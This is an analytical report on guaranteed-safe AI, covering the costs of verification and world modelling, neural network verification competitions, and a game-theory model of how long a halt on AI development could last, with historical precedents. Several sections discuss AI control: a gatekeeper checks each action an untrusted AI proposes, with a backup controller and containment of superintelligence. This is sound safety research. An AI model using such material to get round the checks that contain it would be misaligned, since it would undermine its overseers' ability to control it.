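Cyc gives an idea of how much reading this could involve. Suppose an AI drafted a million axioms in a day and three people had to review each one. If each review took one minute, the job would take about 28 person-years. If it took 11 minutes, as long as Cyc's builders took to write an axiom, the job would take about 300 person-years, three times the effort of writing Cyc's axioms. AI could reduce the work by directing reviewers to the most doubtful entries, provided people can trust its selection.

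AI would help far more with an actual repeat of seL4 than with either imaginary project. It can now write both code and proofs, and could probably build many of the tools too. If all of that became 100 times faster, the main work left would be the 0.6 person-years for the specifications and the time people needed to decide on the corrections that the proof revealed. The total could fall from 23 person-years to one or two. Verified software may therefore require little human work quite soon, while verified control of physical systems still requires a lot.

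Measurement is the hardest part to speed up, because some of it depends on waiting. Keeping the daily risk from modelling errors below 1 in 10,000 would require the grid model in the earlier example to be wrong in at most one of every 2.9 million five-minute steps. Under a standard statistical rule, engineers could show this with 95% confidence only after about three times that many independent steps without an error, which would take 82 years on one grid.

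Engineers could instead test the model against old records, measure thousands of devices at once, or rely on physical laws that others have already tested. But old records don't show how people will use equipment they haven't bought yet, and thousands of identical inverters can all fail for the same reason. A model of winter demand with millions of new heat pumps also needs data from many of them over at least one cold winter, no matter how quickly AI writes the model.

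## Computing power: what the programmes state and what experiments suggest

More computing power could speed up much of the work, though not the parts that have to wait for winter. Few figures have been published for how much the programmes need. ARIA expects its cybersecurity teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average eight-week cycle. If an AI chip rents for £2 an hour, that pays for about 75 chips running day and night, whereas companies train frontier models on tens of thousands. This is a poor guide to the cost of a grid controller, because verified software doesn't need the simulated weather and customers that a controller does.

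The £18 million machine-learning award might have produced a better figure. Dalrymple asked applicants how they would divide computing power, money and staff among the four objectives in 2026 and 2027, and how they would get enough computing power without compromising their governance. ARIA then cancelled the award, so nobody carried out such a plan. LawZero did not state the value of the computing power that NVIDIA donated. The open agency architecture rests on the assumption that its simulation won't need too much computing power, but Kolly and Segerie were unsure whether training an AI in an infra-Bayesian simulation was computationally feasible.

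This partial information isn't enough to calculate a total, so it is more useful to look separately at the four tasks that need computing power: writing the world model, running simulations, searching for proofs and checking them.

### Writing and running the world model

Dalrymple planned to fine-tune copies of an existing frontier model, so ARIA would have paid mainly for adapting and running the copies, not for the original training. Suppose an AI drafts a million axioms, as in the earlier Cyc example, and uses 10,000 tokens (word fragments) for each, including failed drafts. At $10 per million tokens, running the AI would cost $100,000. Having three people each spend one minute reviewing every axiom would take about 28 person-years and cost $5.6 million at $200,000 per person-year. These prices are assumptions, but drafting would cost more than review only if the computing estimate were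 more than 50 times too low.

Simulation can be very cheap or very expensive. Suppose one processor core can simulate a day on the electricity grid in a minute. To show with 95% confidence that harm occurs on fewer than 1 in 10,000 days, engineers need about 30,000 simulated days without harm. That takes 500 core-hours, which cost about £15 at 3p per core-hour.

But this covers only one version of the world model. If the modellers leave 20 yes-or-no questions open, such as whether a certain type of inverter disconnects early, there are about a million versions. Testing them all would cost about £16 million, and ten more open questions would raise that to £16 billion. Training the controller would require more simulated days.

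More detailed simulations also need more computing power. Kolly and Segerie say it isn't feasible to simulate even one room from the molecular level up. In the open agency architecture, narrow agents would therefore train in detailed simulations of small parts of the world. For a power grid, that could mean modelling one substation in detail and the rest of the country roughly.

### Proving something about two neurons

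The computing power needed to search for a proof is harder to estimate, because it can increase very rapidly as a system grows. Neural networks are a good example. In a common design, each neuron adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

A toy grid controller might have two such neurons. Its input x is how far the grid's frequency is from its target, on a scale from −1 to 1. The first neuron outputs x when x is positive, and the second outputs −x when x is negative. The controller adds the two outputs to set the battery power y, and the engineers want a proof that y never exceeds 1.5.

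Testing can't settle this, because x can take infinitely many values. A verifier starts with a quick upper bound. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so y is at most 2. That is true but too loose, because it ignores the fact that the two neurons are never on together. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases:

If x ≥ 0, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x ≤ 1.

If x ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0, so y = −x ≤ 1.

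Both bounds are below 1.5, which completes the proof. Researchers call this method branch and bound. When the bound in one case is still too loose, the verifier splits that case on another neuron.

A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Good bounds usually eliminate nearly all of them, but this isn't guaranteed. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) explains that verification is NP-complete even for networks this simple, so no known method is fast in every case. If a verifier had to try every combination, a thousand times more computing power would let it handle only about ten more neurons.

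### Why checking is cheaper

An AI may try a million proofs before one works, but the checker has to read only the one that worked. In the toy example, the certificate would list where to split and which equations to add up in each case. The checker then repeats two short sums without having to search for a useful split.

Anyone can check that a network *can* fail by running the failing input through it, but showing that it never fails requires a certificate covering every case. Isac and colleagues added such certificates to a verifier called Marabou and tested it on small networks that advise pilots how to avoid collisions. Marabou found no possible failure in 113 problems. Producing the certificates added 5.7% to its running time on average, and checking them took about a third as long as the original search.

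A threefold saving is modest. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), certificates of this type contain the verifier's whole tree of cases, so a longer search produces a longer certificate. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) states that the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The function B in the earlier grid example could save far more because the certificate is B itself, though a checker would still have to confirm that B meets its conditions for every state of the grid.

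Even when checking saves little computing, it lets people trust a small program instead of a large one. Isac and colleagues' checker rejected 77 of 1.46 million cases, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. A slower, more exact program confirmed Marabou's conclusions in all 77. The checker must be reliable too, and Marabou's own checker also rounds its numbers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) therefore recommends writing checkers in languages that let people prove the checker correct.

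### From a hundred neurons to a million

Kolly and Segerie wrote in 2023 that the best methods could verify networks of a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. The sizes are plausible, but researchers proved different kinds of things in the two years.

The collision-avoidance networks are the standard example from 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe them as having 300 neurons and five inputs. The proofs cover whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. In 2022 the competition added a much larger network, VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but the proofs required for it are narrower. A verifier has to prove that small changes to the pixels of one particular picture won't change its label, which gives no assurance about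 any other picture.

Verifiers have also become much faster at older problems. In 2017 the collision-avoidance problems took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in the neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP) in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven for the previous year. Each tool ran on a single rented machine with at most one graphics chip. The time limits for all 3,618 problems add up to 147.5 hours, so at $2.50 an hour, running one tool on all of them costs at most about $370.

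The table shows how many problems the winning tool solved, either by proving the property or by finding a failure.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | Grid limits nearly hold when demand changes slightly | 68 of 69 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | The certificate is valid in every state | 12 of 12 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Small pixel changes don't change the label | 18 of 18 |
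| Image classifiers trained to be easier to verify | Not listed | Same | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same | 123 of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Paraphrases get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |

The power-grid result is encouraging. These networks predict how to set the generators for a given demand, and the properties cover power balance, line loads, generator limits and voltage. But each problem covers only a single moment and small changes around one known pattern of demand. As their proposers concede, these changes don't exactly match physical laws. A proof for a controller would also have to cover faults, customers and what happens after that moment.

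The control-system certificates are closer to the function B because they must be valid everywhere, but the systems have only two to six variables. If a verifier had to divide each variable's range into ten parts, six variables would give a million combinations and 100 variables would give 10¹⁰⁰. A national grid has far more than 100 variables, so engineers would have to verify it in parts or find a method that doesn't require dividing the ranges.

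Verification can run out of time even on the image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. The winning tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and failed to finish 2,994 of them. For one pair of networks, making the network wider raised the share of unfinished problems from 6.6% to 14.3%. Ladner and colleagues describe this kind of verification as a major computational bottleneck.

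None of these results is yet as strong as guaranteed-safe AI requires, because the competition doesn't require a certificate when a tool reports that a property holds. One tool had 94 errors, meaning wrong answers or failures to supply a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, had ten such errors, but none on the vision-transformer problems, where it reported success on all 200, 77 more than the winner. A false success there would be hard to catch because the proposers had removed most transformer problems with known failures, so ACT's results on these problems should be checked independently before anyone relies on them.

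Writing a good verifier no longer takes much human work. A two-person team built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems in the main part of the competition, compared with the winner's 3,164, and had no recorded errors.

### Attempts on language models

Language models use transformers, which are harder to bound than simpler networks because they combine their inputs in more complex ways. The small vision transformers in the table have only two or three layers and classify small pictures, yet the winner left more than a third of the problems involving them unsolved.

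In the competition's language problems, the network to be verified is a tiny classifier rather than a transformer. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the classifier uses them to decide, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The proposers generated paraphrases of each sentence and drew the smallest box around their numbers. The classifier had to give the right answer everywhere in the box. The winner settled all 1,080 problems, but it settled 662 of them by finding a point in the box where the classifier was wrong. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

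*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and reports tests on the whole of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. The tests check whether GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input change slightly. Tracking all 50,257 possible tokens closely was infeasible, so the method tracks the leading candidates and uses a rougher bound for the rest. In one set of 50 samples, the method agreed with the reference answer on 25, was too conservative to certify the other 25, and made no false certifications.

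Such caution is normal because exact verification is so hard that tools for large networks usually accept bounds that are valid but sometimes too loose to prove a true statement (*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026). *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) suggests instead studying language models through simpler mathematical machines whose abilities are already well understood. This might eventually let researchers predict what a design can and can't do, but it is still a research direction.

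Today's largest models have thousands of times as many parameters as GPT-2. The choice of property to verify is a bigger obstacle than model size, because researchers can write "the next token stays the same" as a formula but not "the model never helps anyone design a pathogen".

### Checking each action

Engineers don't have to prove anything about the whole network if a gatekeeper checks each action before it takes effect. Dalrymple's plan for the machine-learning award included this approach. An untrusted AI proposes an action, and the gatekeeper looks for a proof that the action is safe. If it finds none in time, a backup controller takes over, so every permitted action must leave the power grid in a state that the backup can handle. Dalrymple wanted the backup to have stronger guarantees in more situations, even if it did the job less well. For example, it might keep more power stations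 in reserve than necessary.

The AI can then be any size, because the gatekeeper examines only its actions. The backup still needs a proof in advance, but engineers can make it small and simple. However, the gatekeeper must check actions for as long as the system runs. A decision every five minutes means about 105,000 checks a year. If each takes a minute on a $2.50-an-hour machine, they cost about $4,400 a year.

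Speed is a bigger problem than cost. The competition's power-grid problems had an average time limit of ten minutes, twice the time between decisions. Checking one action should be easier than checking a network's response to a whole range of demand, but the gatekeeper also has to check the action's possible consequences. Dalrymple considered a faster method, in which a trained network estimates the probability of harm. Its estimates are certain to be right only in the limit of infinite computing power, so engineers would give up part of the guarantee to gain speed.

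This approach suits machines whose actions have effects engineers can model. It is much less useful for a chatbot, because the gatekeeper would need a model of what people might do with each answer. Dalrymple was also mainly concerned with harm from the AI system itself, so such a gatekeeper would not stop somebody else's AI from attacking the grid.

### Whether computers or people are the tighter limit

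For a gatekeeper on one electricity grid, human modelling looks like a tighter limit than computing power. In the rough estimates above, reviewing a million axioms costs about 50 times as much as generating them, and a year of run-time checks costs less than a person earns in a month or two. The competition shows that one ordinary machine can verify useful properties of a grid network once someone has written them down. This evidence is moderate, because the cost estimates depend on assumed prices and none of the programmes has built a complete world model whose computing costs we could examine.

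Simulation is the most likely exception, because each open question about the grid can double the number of versions to simulate. Engineers would do better to measure how the inverters behave, or to find one proof that covers all the versions, than to buy more computers, and both of those are modelling work.

When proving things about an entire frontier model, however, the obstacle is the search for a proof, and better methods would help much more than a larger budget for chips. The case for prioritising people over computing power is also weaker for the open agency architecture, which has to model far more than a grid. The reviewer who doubted that its simulation would be as easy to build as the Large Hadron Collider was especially worried about computing power.

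## How many years rival powers could accept: the model in ARIA's 2024 thesis

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis uses a small game-theory model to examine how long competing countries would wait for guaranteed-safe AI. This is separate from how long the AI would take to build, which depends partly on staff and computing power. The model is also the background to the "<15 years" condition.

In the model, two powers decide whether to restrict superhuman AI to systems with quantitative guarantees until society-wide defence is in place. They keep developing and using superhuman AI in the meantime. Researchers would not have its help during a halt, so the same work could take longer.

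The 10-year figure for a successful programme is an input to the model, and Dalrymple doesn't derive it from tasks, staff or money. In July 2026 he recalled saying in 2022 that the open agency architecture would take 5 to 10 years, while the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy had expected 30 to 60 (The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*).

### How the model works

Each power, or player, chooses either "safe design" or "mainstream" AI. Three quantities determine what safe design costs:

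- T is the number of years the restriction lasts.
- α0 is the share of unrestricted AI's economic value that the players still get during those years.
- γ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit a year from now. Dalrymple uses 1/1.0533, from the US federal funds rate when he wrote the thesis.

Together they give α, the share of AI's total value that remains if a player accepts the restriction:

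α = α0(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

The term γᵀ is the share of all future value, after discounting, that arrives once the restriction has ended. For T = 10 it is about 0.595, so about 40% of the value would otherwise have arrived in the first ten years. In his main example, Dalrymple assumes that the players still get 16.9% of the value from those years. This gives α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66. With a ten-year restriction, the players therefore lose about a third of AI's total discounted value to them.

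A catastrophic accident scores 0, and winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out to be safe scores 1. The other inputs are:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an accident with mainstream AI | 50% |
| Chance of an accident with safe design | 0.6% |
| Chance that a player using safe design beats a mainstream rival | 5% |
| Chance of winning if both choose the same | 50% |
| Share of the value left to the loser if mainstream AI wins | 10% |
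| Share left to the loser if safe design wins | At least 99% |

The last figure is so high because Dalrymple intends safe design to be a shared, multilateral project. With a loser's share of exactly 99%, the average player gets 99.5% of the value, and the four possible payoffs are:

Both safe: 0.994 × 0.995 × α = 0.66.

Safe against a mainstream rival: 0.05 × 0.994 × α + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.08.

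Mainstream against a safe rival: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.99 × α = 0.51.

Both mainstream: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.28.

These match the published results:

| Own choice | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players choose safe design, a player who switches alone gets 0.51 instead of 0.66. If both choose mainstream AI, a player who switches alone gets 0.08 instead of 0.28. Both outcomes are therefore stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

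Both players do better if both choose safe design, but with these payoffs, a player should choose it only if it is at least 57% confident that its rival will too.

### The longest stable restriction

The thesis doesn't give a formula for the longest T at which "all safe" stays stable, but one follows from its inputs. The results from here on are recalculations unless attributed to Dalrymple.

A player who keeps to safe design gets 0.989α, and one who cheats on a safe rival gets 0.475 + 0.049α. Keeping to it is better if α is at least 0.505. That makes sense, since a cheat almost always wins the race but then has only an even chance of avoiding an accident. Solving for T gives

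T ≤ ln[(1 − α0) / (0.505 − α0)] / ln(1.0533).

The limit is about 17 years if α0 is 16.9%, 14 years if it is 5%, and 13 years if it is zero. Early income from safe AI therefore affects the limit less than one might expect. If α0 is above 50.5%, there is no limit, because safe AI is then worth more than an even chance of getting everything.

ARIA's two conditions, a restriction of under 15 years and over 5% of unrestricted AI's potential value, are close to this boundary but don't guarantee stability. A 15-year restriction needs an α0 of about 8.6%. At 15 years and 5%, a player gets 0.48 by complying and 0.50 by cheating. Dalrymple probably rounded the conditions, so they shouldn't be treated as precise limits.

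It is also unclear whether AI under such restrictions could earn 5%. In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple estimated that 5–12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify so tightly that each has only one correct answer. A contained superhuman AI could do those tasks without hiding anything in its output. Using those percentages as α0 would allow about 14 to 16 years. But a share of today's GDP is not a share of AI's potential value, and Dalrymple called the 5–12% far less than unrestricted AI could offer. People would also need time to write the specifications, so the income would start lower, but the model keeps α0 constant.

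The thesis includes a chart with three combinations of time and income, which Dalrymple describes in the accessible version. The payoffs below are recalculated. For the last row, the chart's description gives 20% instead of the appendix's 16.9%, but the difference changes little.

| Point on the chart | T | α0 | Both safe | Cheating on a safe rival | Both mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current perception | 30 years | 3% | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
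| Perception after a successful programme | 13 years | 6% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 years | 16.9% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If the work would take 30 years, both players would rather race than wait, which Dalrymple calls deadlock. ARIA hoped to convince them that it would take about 13 years. That would be barely short enough for them to wait, because the gain from complying is 0.03 and a player would need to be about 87% confident that its rival would comply too.

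The prisoner's dilemma lies between stability and deadlock. Both players prefer a joint restriction to a race, but each would gain by cheating. If α0 is 16.9%, this is the case for restrictions of about 17 to 39 years. An agreement of that length could hold if it were perfectly enforced, but not if it relied on good intentions.

### If AI seems less dangerous

Dalrymple chose the 50% accident risk as the "minimally confident" value, because a guess of 50% can never be more than 50 percentage points from the truth. It is a reasonable way to express ignorance rather than a forecast, but the results depend heavily on it.

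| Accident risk of mainstream AI | Longest stable T, α0 = 16.9% | α0 = 5% | α0 = 0 | Longest T with perfect enforcement, α0 = 16.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 years | 14 years | 13 years | 39 years |
| 30% | 8 years | 7 years | 7 years | 26 years |
| 20% | 5 years | 4 years | 4 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 18 years |
| 5% | 11 months | 10 months | 9 months | 16 years |

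The published case of 10 years and 16.9% is stable only if the players estimate the accident risk at 34% or more. If they estimate it at 20%, an agreement that relies on their self-interest lasts 5 years, half the time Dalrymple assumes the work will take.

Dalrymple has since lowered his own risk estimate. In the interview he put the total risk of an AI catastrophe below 5%, split among five scenarios of about 1% each. Most of them involve war, misuse or competition for land. In the scenario most like the model's accident, he is wrong to expect capable AI to converge on wisdom. If the accident risk is only 1%, no restriction of any length is stable in the model, because a power does slightly better by cheating even at T = 0.

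He reached a similar conclusion, saying that the chance of an agreement to slow frontier AI was largely gone. Alignment was going well enough, he said, that each side now had more to fear from a rival's secret cheating than from its own AI. He also pointed to a reported Chinese effort to make advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML. He thought a serious warning event could still make such an agreement possible, and that the United States and China could agree to limit misuse.

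This is weak evidence that a long restriction is impossible. Dalrymple's optimism comes largely from his own conversations with AI models, and he says the evidence is too personal to pass on. But the outcome of the game depends on what governments believe, and they will accept much less delay if they come to share his view. Ammann also considers a timely consensus less likely, and the 2026 thesis omits the model.

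### What ordinary life is worth

The model is much too pessimistic about waiting because it assigns zero value to a year in which safe AI earns nothing, the same as a year after a catastrophe. People who were waiting for safe AI would be alive and would still have today's economy.

If a year of ordinary life is worth 40% as much as a year with unrestricted AI, the longest stable restriction rises from 14 to about 39 years, given a 50% accident risk and 5% of AI's extra value still available. If ordinary life is worth 50% as much, there is no limit on how long the restriction can last.

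*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, avoids this problem by scoring a world where nobody builds superintelligence as zero and a catastrophe as a large negative number. If W is the gain from winning and D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe, cheating on a rival who has paused stops paying once the accident risk exceeds

W / (W + D).

The threshold is an accident risk of 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race. Neither do the limits for a stable restriction in Dalrymple's model, because a player who cheats on a safe rival either wins with mainstream AI or shares in the rival's safe design.

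The essay's model doesn't include time, so it can't be used to estimate how long a pause would last. But its scale can be used in Dalrymple's model. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, ordinary life scores 0.9. With a 5% accident risk and 5% of AI's extra value still available, the longest stable restriction is then about 10 years instead of 10 months.

A reader of the essay objected that leaders may value winning much more than this. An ageing leader who would otherwise die could live more or less for ever if superintelligence came soon. In that case 0.9 is too high, and waiting becomes harder to accept again. Nobody has measured how governments would weigh these outcomes. This choice of scale can change the answer by decades, so the model's limits are more useful for showing what matters than for predicting how long an agreement would last.

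### Whether the rival is cheating

The 17-year limit also assumes that a player is certain its rival will comply. At 17.4 years, the player gains nothing by complying even if the rival does too, so any doubt makes mainstream AI the better choice. The limit falls to about 16 years if the player is 90% confident, 14 years at 75%, and 11 years at 60%.

Dalrymple hoped ARIA's tools would become a shared platform on which countries could check certificates from each other's AI systems and confirm that the systems met agreed rules. But a certificate covers only the system a country submits, not any it keeps secret. In the interview, Dalrymple argued that a data centre can be hidden under a mountain and, unlike a nuclear test, gives off no signal that spreads through the air or ground.

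Imperfect inspection would still help. Suppose inspection has an even chance of catching a cheat in time, and that the other player then switches to mainstream AI too. The cheat would often end up with 0.28 instead of 0.51. With α0 at 16.9%, the longest stable restriction would rise from 17 to about 26 years if the accident risk is 50%, and from 5 to 12 years if it is 20%. For countries that think the risk is fairly low, better inspection would therefore add more time than any plausible increase in income from safe AI would.

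### Discount rates, unequal rivals and an unknown finish

Dalrymple chose the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans, to reflect how large investors value time, but a government deciding whether to risk a catastrophe might be much more patient. With the other inputs as published, a discount rate of 1% would extend the longest stable restriction from 17 years to 91, and a rate of 3% would extend it to 31. A rate of 10%, which might suit a leader who mostly cares about the next election, would shorten it to 9.5 years, slightly too short for Dalrymple's 10-year case.

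Dalrymple himself tested a 1% rate for a 10-year restriction. As the accident risk rises, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt and then to "no conflict", where safe design is best whatever the rival does. According to a recalculation, these changes occur at accident risks of about 9% and 90%.

Real rivals would also differ in their chances of winning and their beliefs about risk. A player with an 80% chance of winning an open race has less to gain from an agreement, so in the published case it needs to be about 69% confident in its rival instead of 57%. Different beliefs about risk matter more. If one government puts the accident risk at 50% and the other at 20%, the agreement is stable for only 5 years, because the less worried government will want to leave.

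Trust is harder with more than two players. If a country faces five rivals and is separately 90% confident that each will comply, it can be only 59% confident that all five will.

Dalrymple also keeps the accident risk of safe design at 0.6% however long the restriction lasts. He said in the interview that containers might hold a superintelligence for at least another 20 or 30 years. But if each year of using contained AI carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, the longest stable restriction in the main example would fall from 17 to about 14 years.

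The assumption that everyone knows T in advance is the hardest to defend. T depends partly on effort, but the model leaves this out. In the interview, Dalrymple described an audit of humanity's scientific models that could involve many thousands to hundreds of thousands of scientists. The players could presumably shorten T by paying for more of them, but the thesis contains no estimate of by how much.

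Uncertainty about T can make an agreement easier to start but harder to keep. Suppose α0 is 5%, the accident risk is 50%, and the work is equally likely to take 5 or 25 years. The average is 15 years, and a certain wait of that length would be slightly too long, but the chance of finishing in 5 years makes complying worthwhile at the start. If the work isn't finished after 5 years, the players learn that they have 20 more to wait. That is well above the 14-year limit, so cheating becomes the better choice, and a government that foresees this might never sign.

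The work might also fail. Suppose it either succeeds after 10 years or never does, and the restriction becomes permanent if it fails. With α0 at 16.9%, the players would need to believe the work had at least a 68% chance of success for the agreement to be stable from the start. In 2023, Dalrymple gave the open agency architecture about a 30% chance of working in time.

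## How long a negotiated halt could last: proposals, precedents and limits

Earlier agreements between rivals and estimates of how quickly a limit on AI training would stop working provide firmer evidence of how long a halt could last than Dalrymple's game model does. Some campaigners propose a halt of a set number of years, while others want it to last until people know how to continue safely, which might take decades.

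### Proposals with a number of years

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other research could continue, as the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), and people could keep using AI products already on the market. Fortune (2023) reported that the letter called for a "verifiable" pause without explaining how verification would work, and urged governments to impose one if the companies refused. No leading company stopped. The six months requested was half the minimum that Kolly and Segerie gave for the open agency architecture a month later.

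Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates how much time different amounts of political will would provide for safety work. A strong international agreement might provide ten years, during which AI would still advance, slowly and under control. Without one, the US government might secure one to three years, and a leading company might have only its lead over competitors, two to nine months. These are planning assumptions and don't show that governments would agree to ten years.

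The most detailed plan of this length is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its six authors, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. AI would reach the level of top human experts after about five years and stay there until people were very confident that they could align something smarter. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the pause could continue indefinitely if they never became confident. The 2040 date is therefore a guess about when people would be confident enough to proceed.

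AI 2040 also describes an alternative, Plan S, in which development actually halts. In the preferred version, development stops for at least three to five years and then resumes at a slower pace than in the main plan.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan for avoiding human extinction from AI, states the longest period. Its first set of measures should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, if governments carry them out correctly. International institutions would then keep the system stable, and in the last phase researchers would develop a science of measuring intelligence and "safe-by-design AI engineering". Guaranteed-safe AI belongs in that last phase, so researchers would have less than 20 years to develop it if they waited for the institutions before starting.

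### Halts without an end date

The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, calls for a ban on development until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. The statement sets no date and doesn't define how broad the consensus must be.

MIRI's draft agreement also has unlimited duration, and MIRI expects it might need to last decades. MIRI suggests several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a field of alignment research with years of success and an established consensus that its methods work. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting them. So even if guaranteed-safe AI succeeded completely, the halt might have to continue for other reasons.

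MIRI considers a fixed five-year pause much better than the current race, but possibly too short because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Its draft would let governments end a long halt early if alignment turned out to be easier.

The draft has unlimited duration, but a country could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. It would have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters before leaving, and the other countries could still act against it if it then tried to build superintelligence. But a country determined to race would probably refuse to give up or disable its clusters, so the draft secures only the 12-month notice period, provided the country gives notice.

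In one example from Keep the Future Human, the US government would stop training runs above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, press other countries to do the same, and warn that it might lift the pause if they refused.

| Proposal | Length | What would end it | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | At least 6 months | The end of the period, though stronger systems should also wait until people are confident in them | Other AI research and existing products |
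| Greenblatt's Plan A | 10 years | The planned period | Slow, controlled development |
| AI 2040's main plan | About 10 years | Very high confidence in alignment | Development up to the level of top experts |
| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years | Foundations for powerful AI under human control | Research on those foundations |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No fixed term | Scientific consensus and public support | AI short of superintelligence |
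| MIRI's draft | No fixed term | Several conditions, including consensus on alignment methods | Existing models, narrow AI and smaller training runs |
| Keep the Future Human example | No fixed term | Possibly other countries' refusal to join | Training below 10²⁷ operations |

What a halt would still allow matters a good deal to people working on guaranteed-safe AI. MIRI would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ operations.

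If an NVIDIA H100 chip costs £2 an hour and runs at half its top speed, 10²³ operations cost about £110,000 and 10²⁴ about £1.1 million. Dalrymple's plan to adapt an existing frontier model might therefore be legal if it used approved training methods. LawZero would not be allowed to train a new general model on the scale of today's largest ones.

### Four earlier halts

| Agreement | What it limited | Planned length | How long it held | How it ended |
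|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | All nuclear tests by the United States, Soviet Union and Britain | One year at first, then open-ended | November 1958 to September 1961, 2 years and 10 months | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| SALT I interim agreement | American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles | 5 years from October 1972 | The full term, and informally until 1986 | It expired, and the United States later abandoned the limits |
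| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's uranium enrichment, stockpile and centrifuges | Mostly 10 to 15 years | January 2016 to May 2018, 2 years and 4 months, with all parties | The United States withdrew, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 |
| US gain-of-function pause | Government funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous | Until the government had new review rules | October 2014 to December 2017, 3 years and 2 months | The government adopted the rules |

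The test moratorium is the closest comparison in one respect, because rival powers stopped developing a technology they were racing to improve. They stopped without a treaty or inspections, while their negotiators in Geneva worked on a permanent ban. The Soviet Union announced its return to testing at the end of August 1961 and exploded a bomb within two days, so it must have prepared beforehand. The United States resumed testing two weeks later. The nuclear powers carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year.

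An AI halt could end the same way if companies kept their chips and research teams ready, and it would be harder to monitor than a halt to nuclear tests. In 1963 the three powers permanently banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could check compliance, but still allowed underground tests, which were much harder to tell from earthquakes.

SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads. A limit on computing power has the same weakness if researchers can keep building more capable AI with the same amount of computation. More encouragingly, both governments kept to the temporary agreement after it expired because they were still negotiating the next one.

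The Iran deal had detailed limits, regular inspections and an end date for each restriction. Inspectors were reporting that Iran had complied when a new American president withdrew. Good verification therefore can't protect an agreement from a change of government. The comparison is otherwise poor, because stronger countries lifted sanctions on a weaker one in return for limits on its nuclear program, whereas an AI halt would require the leading countries to restrict themselves.

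The gain-of-function pause is the only one of the four that ended because officials met its stated condition, which was a new procedure for reviewing experiments, not proof that the experiments were safe. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and officials later let ten of them continue. It applied only to research funded with American public money, so it provides little evidence about rival states. But it shows that an exit condition can become easier to meet than the public might expect, and an agreement that ended when "experts approve a safety plan" would have the same problem.

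Some arms control agreements have lasted much longer. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was supposed to last indefinitely and was in force for about 31 years. The United States withdrew in 2019 after Russian violations (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2024). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so the treaty worked as planned for at most 12 of its 15 years.

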